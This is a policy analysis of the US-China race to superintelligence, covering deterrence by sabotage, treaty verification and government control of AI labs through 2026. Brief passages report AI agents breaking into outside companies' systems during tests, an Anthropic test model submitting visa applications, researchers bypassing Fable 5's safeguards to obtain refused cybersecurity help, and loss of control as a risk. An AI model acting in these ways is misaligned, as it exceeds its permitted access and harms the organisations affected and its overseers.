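Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might alarm a government just as much.

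War could also start by mistake. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each expect to win. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. A country that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons; the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A race would also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And a government that thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might fire them early, even if it was wrong.

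Besides the danger of war, Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose the race and that everyone might lose control of the AI. They think racing makes loss of control more likely because unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI and rivals are less willing to work together on safety. The least cautious developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. A government deciding whether to race therefore has to weigh the danger of losing to a rival against the danger of losing control.

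### How the risk of catastrophe changes the choice

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how much depends on that judgement. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −50. If both hold back, each gets 50, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. A catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each country, whoever caused it.

In the safer version, the chance of catastrophe is 2% if one country races and 4% if both do. A country that races alone can expect

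0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78.

In the more dangerous version, the chances are 5% and 10%.

| What a country does | Its expected payoff at 2% and 4% | Its expected payoff at 5% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Races while the other holds back | 78 | 45 |
| Holds back, as does the other | 50 | 50 |
| Races, as does the other | −16 | −77.5 |
| Holds back while the other races | −69 | −97.5 |

At the lower risk, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, racing brings 78 instead of 50, and if its rival races, racing brings −16 instead of −69. Both therefore race and get −16, although each would get 50 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back do little to prevent it, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if it fully trusts the other to keep its own.

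At the higher risk, a country prefers to hold back if its rival does, because 50 is better than 45, but it still prefers to race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Both mutual restraint and a race are stable in this game. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and argue that it describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

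With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk from a single racer passes about 4.5%. If that risk passes about 6.8%, and doubles when both countries race, a country should hold back even if its rival doesn't, because joining the race would add more danger than the chance of winning is worth.

In a stag hunt, each side also has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. At risks of 5% and 10%, holding back makes sense only if a country is more than 80% sure that its rival will do the same. At 6% and 12%, it needs to be only 36% sure. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. In their own example, with different payoffs, a country would need to be only about 11% sure. But a large gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race isn't enough to make the required confidence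 low. At risks of 5% and 10% the gap is enormous, yet a country has to be 80% sure because racing alone is almost as good for it as mutual restraint.

The game also assumes that both governments agree about the risk. If one believes the safer version and the other believes the more dangerous one, the first will race regardless, and the second will then race too, even though it would have preferred to avoid a race.

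The game does not let governments slow down without stopping, watch each other or change their minds, all of which real governments can do. It also leaves out war, sabotage, private companies and every other country. Above all, nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell 4% from 5%.

Many estimates are higher than either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. If one racer created a 10% risk and two created a 20% risk, the game would favour holding back even if the other side raced. AI companies may keep going partly because their leaders don't think stopping would make anyone safer. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. If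 a second racer adds no danger, racing is always the better response to a rival who races.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to prevent a race by threatening to sabotage anyone who tries to win it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They also fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind, which they compare to Russian roulette with the whole world at stake.

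Their scheme is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. Each country watches its rivals' AI projects and is ready to disable any that threatens its survival. If countries expect this, they have little to gain from starting such a project. A country would begin with covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. At each stage, the other side would have a chance to back down.

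MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name implies, because a country following it would act before its rival had finished building the dangerous system, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is already feasible. Data centres for the most advanced AI are very large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. The supply chain for AI chips is fragile, and most labs have poor security. They want countries to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection itself as a drastic escalation.

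That advice conflicts with the tight security Aschenbrenner wants for the labs. A network that keeps Chinese spies away from model weights also keeps out Chinese saboteurs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of ballistic missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Security that makes theft less likely could therefore increase the risk of war.

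### What a rival could see

A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, which helps nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI research gives no such signal. A country might spread the work over many sites or hide its data centres. Even if its rivals found every building, they might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI had become.

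Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give countries leverage to demand them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Bensinger work, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular, because a country needs a credible threat to get inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme. They add that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and don't need much encouragement to do more. This defends the scheme against the charge that it creates the problem, but it doesn't show that spies could see enough. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much its progress had sped up, and a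 foreign agency would usually have less information.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks' main example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI considers that line far too late, because a country might have only days or weeks to respond. A developer could also hand over a little more of the research to AI each month, without taking a step big enough to justify an attack. At Anthropic, AI has already sped up research considerably while people remain involved, and no single day stands out as the one when a rival should have acted.

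Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

The comparison is weaker than it appears, because automated research might cross the threshold without outsiders noticing. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, so uncertainty about the exact threshold does little harm in that case. Countries could still agree on earlier warning signs, and Hendrycks and Khoja want regular talks to make the lines clearer, but that would take substantial cooperation between rivals.

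### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Sabotage may only delay a determined government. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium program, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack corrupted an AI training run, the developer could go back to an earlier saved version. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, yet both kept making progress. A few games are weak evidence, but this is the result one would expect if each attack delays a project by some months and both sides would sacrifice almost anything to win.

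RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going and hope the attack fails. To give it a reason to stop, rivals would have to threaten something worse, which means attacks on other targets and a greater risk of war.

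The attacker would also have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might consider American dominance less dangerous than nuclear war, which would make their threat of sabotage a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could instead promise massive retaliation, harden its data centres and hide its progress. They admit this would be risky, but say it is not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed rules.

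Hendrycks and Khoja say the scheme can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. It could steer a rival away from the most dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. A government that kept going despite repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real but much smaller than the benefit of preventing superintelligence, and a country might have to carry out a series of attacks on a nuclear power to get them.

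Some analysts at RAND would rather reduce the incentive to attack AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry more resilient, whereas Hendrycks wants projects to stay vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war.

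MIRI would keep the threats but set the limit much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering too many of them in one place. Rivals can see factories and large data centres more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But a limit that early would forbid most advanced AI development, making it a worldwide halt that countries enforce with threats.

### Whether countries would keep a treaty

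Aschenbrenner calls an international treaty "fanciful" because a country could easily break out of it and would gain enormously by doing so. Stephen Clare, who works on AI governance, complained that the essay argues for this conclusion in only about 140 words.

Clare suggests that inspections, controls built into chips and rules for cloud computing companies might make it hard to break out of a treaty, and that governments might not want to if they took the dangers seriously and the treaty gave them a share in the benefits and the decisions. Clare adds that countries could agree on less than a complete halt, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on arms control, nuclear proliferation and missile defence. The limits on missile defence are the closest precedent because a working shield could have upset the nuclear balance, as superintelligence might. However, neither superpower could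 have built a shield secretly in a few months, as Aschenbrenner fears a country could do with AI.

Arms control is rare even when it would save both sides money. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argue that this is because inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but a country that shows them too much gives away military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology's civilian and military versions look alike and when it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

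AI in general fits that description, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty covering all of it. They think a ban on superintelligence is more promising, because training it would require the largest data centres and nobody yet depends on it. But superintelligence is harder to separate from other AI than this suggests, because frontier labs sell their most capable models to the public, and the next model may be both an ordinary product and a step towards superintelligence. Inspectors could find the data centres from satellite images, but they would still have to learn what was happening inside. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

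Rob Bensinger wants the United States to lead an alliance that prohibits smarter-than-human AI everywhere and indefinitely. If other governments aren't ready for that, he would first restrict advanced AI to a small number of computing clusters under common monitoring, with no exceptions for any government. He intends the clusters to make a shutdown possible once enough countries want one, not to serve as a joint project to build AGI.

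He considers a ban much easier to achieve than the breakthroughs Aschenbrenner's plan needs, because governments routinely ban things and often copy each other's bans. He thinks it wouldn't matter much if they overreacted. The comparison makes the ban look a little too easy, because most bans still work despite some cheating, but this one might fail if a single country got away with it.

One reader asked how anyone would define smarter-than-human AI, since a chess program is already smarter than humans at chess. Bensinger said governments could start by banning training runs above a certain size. Another reader thought many officials would agree that cooperation was safer in principle but would not trust it unless someone explained who would run the institutions, who would pay for them and what would happen if America and China disagreed.

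### How inspectors would check a halt

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have since written such a plan, including the full text of a draft agreement. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could independently check the other's compliance. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times the upper limit, so no lab could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing models.

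Verification would work roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence agencies and police find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, compulsory reports, whistleblowers and inspections.
2. Governments track every new chip from the few factories that can make it.
3. Owners move their chips to monitored sites. Elsewhere, nobody may gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
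4. Inspectors at the sites check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices in the chips may later do part of this work.
5. When a lab trains a medium-sized model, inspectors confirm that it uses only approved methods. A new method would be a sign of forbidden research.
6. Governments interview AI researchers and protect whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research the agreement would ban.

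The limit on chips is strict enough to matter. At about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned size. But they could pass the lower threshold in about a week, so small groups could still break the rules on a small scale.

Inspections can't stop a country that openly leaves the agreement. Other members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A treaty therefore relies on some of the same threats as MAIM, though with agreed limits and inspectors to determine when someone has crossed them. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see deterrence as a way to reach enforceable agreements. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They think that once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of conflict might be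 enough to keep them to the agreement.

Aschenbrenner's worry that a country could break out of an agreement remains serious, because the plan by Scher and colleagues leaves the chips intact. They acknowledge that a country could use those chips to move quickly, and that it might need a decade or more if everyone first dismantled the chips and the factories. They chose to leave the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they trust strong verification and political will to make up for the shorter warning.

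An authoritarian government could also use the monitoring to watch scientists. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but consider it smaller than the danger of staying on the present course, which might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They would limit the new powers to narrow purposes and have several countries control them. These limits would have to last as long as the halt, which could be decades.

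### Research that needs fewer chips

A reader of Bensinger's proposal predicted that a ban on large computing clusters would push researchers to look harder for methods that work on a few ordinary chips. Those who opposed the ban might keep working in secret, much as drug bans led to hidden and sometimes stronger drugs. Governments that had stopped developing AI could then face a system more powerful than any of their own.

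Bensinger agreed that a halt could not be a permanent solution, but thought a well-designed one might last for decades. He wanted people to use that time to work on alignment and on ways to enhance human intelligence. Rendall and colleagues also expected that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

The arithmetic supports the objection. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, work that takes 16 chips now will take one chip in about two and a half years. If automated research doubled the pace, this would take 15 months. Sudden discoveries could be worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

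This is why Scher and colleagues would reluctantly ban some research as well as large training runs. The research ban would slow the search for methods that need less computing power, since most researchers would lose their jobs, their funding or the right to publish such work. But it would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can develop an idea without any visible equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not be robust if someone succeeded with a completely different approach that needed little computing power.

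They also insist that a halt must come before anyone trains an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as limiting training. In late 2025, they thought their plan would work if governments adopted it at once. Since then, by METR's estimate, AI has become the main reason for faster progress at Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would probably need these more intrusive controls.

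### Where the politics stands

The United States and China are far from agreeing to such a treaty. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this did not restrict the development of AI. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still described bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety as an important first step. They think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. In a similar case during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

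In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since called for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

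Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. One of Bensinger's readers still thought the United States should ban development first, because Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why they should stop while American companies carried on. Congress could address that objection with less risk by passing a ban that took effect only when China adopted a matching one, but the two countries would still need a way to check that both had stopped.

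## Whether governments will take over AI development

A government that can't get a treaty can still control the AI companies on its own territory. Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will take charge of its leading labs by 2027 or 2028, and he could be right even if a takeover would be a mistake. By December 2026 the government had blocked or delayed several powerful models, but it was not directing anyone's research.

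### Degrees of control

People use "nationalisation" for anything from a promise made under pressure to outright state ownership. These are the main forms of control, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | What the state does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Obtains promises that it can't enforce | Everything, at some risk to its reputation |
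| Testing before release | Examines a model before the public gets it | Whether and when to release it |
| Licensing | Forbids release until it approves the model | What to build |
| Defence contracting | Sets terms as a customer | Whether to sign, and what to sell to others |
| Compulsion under emergency law | Orders a company to supply or change a product | How to run the rest of its business |
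| State shareholding | Owns part of the company and votes on its affairs | Daily management |
| Merger of companies | Combines rival labs into one national effort | Some of the management, under state direction |
| Ownership | Owns the labs and employs the researchers | Nothing |

The order is only approximate. A licensing office can stop a release, which a shareholder with 5% of the votes can't do, even though buying shares sounds like a bigger step than issuing licences. Testing and licensing apply to finished models. Officials can steer a particular project through a contract, but they would need a merger or ownership to run the research as a whole.

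Aschenbrenner places The Project lower on this scale than his description warrants. His comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin in Situational Awareness suggests contracting, but those companies compete with each other, and Boeing also sells airliners to other customers. In The Project, the labs and cloud companies form a joint venture with the government, the labs merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. This amounts to a merger under state direction, even if private shareholders keep their shares. He concedes that it would still be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

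### Why he thinks it inevitable

Aschenbrenner expects events to persuade officials. He wrote that by 2025 or 2026, AI would earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and solve problems better than people with doctorates. By 2027 or 2028, agents would start to automate software engineering and other office work. Along the way, a model would do something terrifying, such as hacking a critical system or helping a novice make a biological weapon, or the government would discover that Chinese spies had been inside the labs. Officials would then ask whether the United States needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

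Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter of August 1939, officials set up a committee, gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research and later ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, 28 months after the letter. A 28-month delay from April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with alarming hacking abilities, would end in August 2028. That is within Aschenbrenner's window for The Project, but after he expects AI to be doing AI research.

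The state will plausibly get involved in a technology with military uses, but the Project would also require officials to decide that weaker controls were not enough. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, when the situation might change every week. If he is right, officials ought to prefer the Project, but they might still choose regulation because it is familiar and cheaper.

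### Electricity or the atomic bomb

A critic who replied in July 2024 accepted Aschenbrenner's main technical premises but denied that they lead to a Manhattan Project. The critic argued that electricity was also immensely powerful, spread quickly and became essential to war, yet no government kept it to itself. Steel, explosives and computing followed the same pattern. Armed forces buy such things as customers and keep only the last few steps of production secret. A rival that understands electricity and jet engines may still be unable to build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and engineers. Nuclear weapons are an exception because governments oversee an unusually large part of their supply chain.

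The critic argued that whether governments take over AI development depends on how much work it takes to make a trained model useful to the military. The critic used Aschenbrenner's own idea of unhobbling to argue that if a model needs tools and context before it can do anything useful, the armed forces can rent the same model as everyone else and guard only what they add to it. The critic agreed that governments would fight to lock others out if AGI were a single system that could complete any task on command.

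One reader, who worked at an AI start-up, answered that the additions to a model are easy to build. A few engineers there had built effective tools around a model in a few months. A rival would find it much harder to gather the chips for a $100 billion cluster and train the model, just as enriching uranium is the hard part of making a bomb. A government that wanted to keep AGI from China would therefore have to guard the model weights and training methods, which would involve it deeply in the labs' work. Another reader thought the state could take control without a large project, either by offering a lab help with network security in exchange for a say in its decisions or by threatening it.

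Events in 2026 have given both sides some support. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials without any secret military additions, which supports the critic's readers. But the government responded by restricting who could use the model and kept buying AI from competing companies, much as the critic expected.

### Whether officials would notice in time

In 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of some form of soft nationalisation at about 70% if Aschenbrenner's timeline was roughly right. He was answering a narrower question, which was how likely the government was to go at least as far as The Project. A strict licensing system might count as soft nationalisation but would fall well short of The Project. He gave only a little over 40% to AI developing roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. Together, these figures imply about a 30% chance of a takeover, plus any chance of one if AI develops differently.

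Mowshowitz put the chance that both the American and Chinese governments would understand the situation in time at no more than 70%, and worried that even this was foolishly high. Security officials know how to think about a rival country, but he feared they might keep treating AI as a commercial contest and miss the danger from AI itself. He also doubted that contracts would put the government in charge, citing Boeing, which he thought had declined in ways no government would have tolerated in a true arm of the state.

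Another of the critic's readers said governments could become alarmed too late. If the first AI that frightens them can already do AI research, the chips and methods needed to build it may be so widespread that seizing one lab achieves little. Governments would have longer to act if AI learned to do many ordinary jobs some years before it could do research. Someone else replied that this gap was unlikely, since a system able to carry out long tasks could probably also do research.

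Hacking alarmed the US government before AI could do research unaided, so the government took notice earlier than Mowshowitz feared. But it may not have years to decide what to do. METR estimates that AI was already the main reason for faster progress at Anthropic by October 2026.

### Official calls for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closer than any other official body to proposing The Project in its November 2024 recommendation. It recommended that the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Defense Department give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other business. Even this plan, which combined contracts with some emergency powers, would leave the labs in private hands, and Congress has not adopted it.

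In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Energy Department's Genesis Mission and likened the effort's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The department is to link the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, which grew out of the wartime project, in one platform, then use AI to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. AI companies take part as partners. The mission makes the government a more ambitious user of AI, but it does not merge the companies, control their models or set out to build AGI.

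The comparison is also weaker because AI companies can raise their own money. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of national output, or about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis puts the investment committed to Stargate, a private data-centre project, at roughly the same amount. No company would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1942. AI companies don't need a government project to pay for their research, so the government has less power over them as a customer. Companies may no longer be able to fund themselves if the next generation of clusters costs trillions, which is why Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved.

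### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's most direct attempt to overrule a lab began as a contract dispute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put models on classified networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

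In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make firms put government orders first. It also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would bar military contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company's AI model, Claude, as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger.

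The Pentagon chose the label over the Defense Production Act. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a formal finding against the company, and his department ordered the removal of its products from military systems within 180 days. Using the Act would have meant compelling the company under emergency law, which is much higher on the scale. Instead the Pentagon acted as a customer, ending its own purchases from the company and requiring its suppliers to do the same.

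Competition made that choice easier. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. A government that can choose among several labs has less need to seize one, though that might change if one lab were far ahead of the rest.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California rejected the designation under the narrower law, which applies only when an adversary might commit sabotage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. It held that training a model to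 refuse certain tasks can count as manipulating the product, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government, and the company has challenged it.

If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can threaten to exclude any American lab whose safety limits get in its way. It still can't make a lab remove those limits, because a company willing to lose military business can refuse, as Anthropic did.

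### The June 2026 shutdown

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, was a much stronger use of state power. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* describes how it came about. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, the public model, and made it do cybersecurity work it should have refused. The government reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to cut off access for all foreign nationals. An unnamed White House official said the administration had begged the company for hours to cooperate.

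Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government lifted the order after 19 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. Only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, the more restricted model.

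The order's legal basis was doubtful. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a chatbot's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and an essay published by Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department has said potential access does not count as a release. The department might have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that created the relevant category. The dispute ended in a private agreement, so nobody knows whether the order would have survived in court.

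The order was formally an export control, but it worked like revoking a licence, even though no law had required one. It also restricted activity inside the lab more than ordinary licensing would, because it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A government that can bar researchers from using their company's best model can slow the company's research, even if that isn't the aim.

### Licensing in practice

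Trump's executive order on early access to new models, signed ten days before the shutdown, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* classes it as voluntary oversight short of licensing, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* took it as proof that the administration had little interest in regulating AI. On its own, the order belongs near the bottom of the scale, under testing before release.

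OpenAI's experience two weeks after the shutdown weakens that reading. On 26 June, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release about twelve days later. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded that the policy applied to the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

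Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that a licensing system now exists. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, he argues that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. He also argues that companies will not treat the government's requests as optional after watching it shut down a competitor's product. The administration finished its framework for early access in August but has kept it secret. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers.

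People with different politics reach the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order was always going to create compulsory approval under another name. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing system, because the government acts arbitrarily and after a model is already in use.

Conner is right about how companies behave, but the system is more fragile than a real licensing law. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. So the arrangement lasts only as long as companies prefer cooperating to suing. OpenAI lost little by waiting less than two weeks for approval, but a lab facing a six-month delay might well go to court.

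Congress could write the informal system into law. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Members have already introduced bills on frontier AI. Democrats will control Congress from 2027, but according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), they will probably struggle to legislate as fast as the technology changes. Trump prefers to let the industry regulate itself.

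### Talk of state ownership

So far, people have only talked about the strongest forms of government control. In March 2026, soon after the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Futurism reports that he also thought nationalisation did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that technology companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took away office jobs and refused to help the military.

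Altman's remark is weak evidence for the forecast, because he was describing what might be preferable and rejected the prediction itself. It does suggest that the head of a leading lab might resist a government project less fiercely than one would expect, which matters because Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on the labs merging more or less willingly.

By July Trump was discussing government stakes in the big AI companies, which he described as a kind of partnership with the American public. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and US Steel. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5% stake. A stake that size would give taxpayers a share of the profits but little say over research. It could also make the government less willing to slow a company down,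 since a delay would reduce the value of the government's shares.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his administration's term for all AI. Despite the name, its powers are unlike those of The Project. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October. The charter gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. At the meeting, members commissioned a report on the risks and discussed no new laws or rules. They are also overseeing the voluntary accord on safety teams and outside auditors that company heads signed in September.

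The choice of officials fits Aschenbrenner's forecast better. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is building a system for labs to report hacks, breaches and other incidents. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Intelligence and defence officials have thus become the government's main contacts with the labs, as Aschenbrenner predicted, though they are asking only for information.

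Several of the shocks he expected have happened. For example, AI agents have broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for laws to regulate companies like Nvidia. The discovery of spies inside a lab might provoke a stronger reaction, but so far alarm has led politicians to propose rules for private companies.

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so the absence of a merger in 2026 does not refute it. Controls on release could also prove inadequate in the way he expects. An intelligence explosion would depend on models that a lab uses for its own research, and the lab could keep those models from the public for months. A government that checked only the models companies wanted to sell might learn about the internal ones late, then decide that it needed people inside the labs.

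## Whether one government project would be safer

Even if the US government can take over AI development, it might do better to leave several companies competing under strict rules. Aschenbrenner thinks a single project would keep out spies, end the race between American labs, put elected leaders in command and give the country a longer lead, leaving more time for safety work. The fullest analysis of this choice, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), finds it very unclear whether he is right. Its tentative best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power.

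### Security, speed and the domestic race

The case for a single project is strongest on security. A merger would leave fewer networks to defend, and the project could use the government's defences. Forethought accepts that the project's model weights would probably be harder to steal, but expects rivals to try harder and perhaps sooner, before the defences were ready. A very large project could also give spies more openings than several smaller ones, because it would have more people and buildings.

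The government could instead protect several labs, or require them to protect themselves. In an online discussion of the analysis, one participant expected the government to achieve SL4, the second-highest of RAND's security levels, and perhaps SL5, for two to five projects, but nobody has tried this. Aschenbrenner's case would be much stronger if the government could properly secure only one project, and Forethought lists this possibility among the ways its own guess could be wrong.

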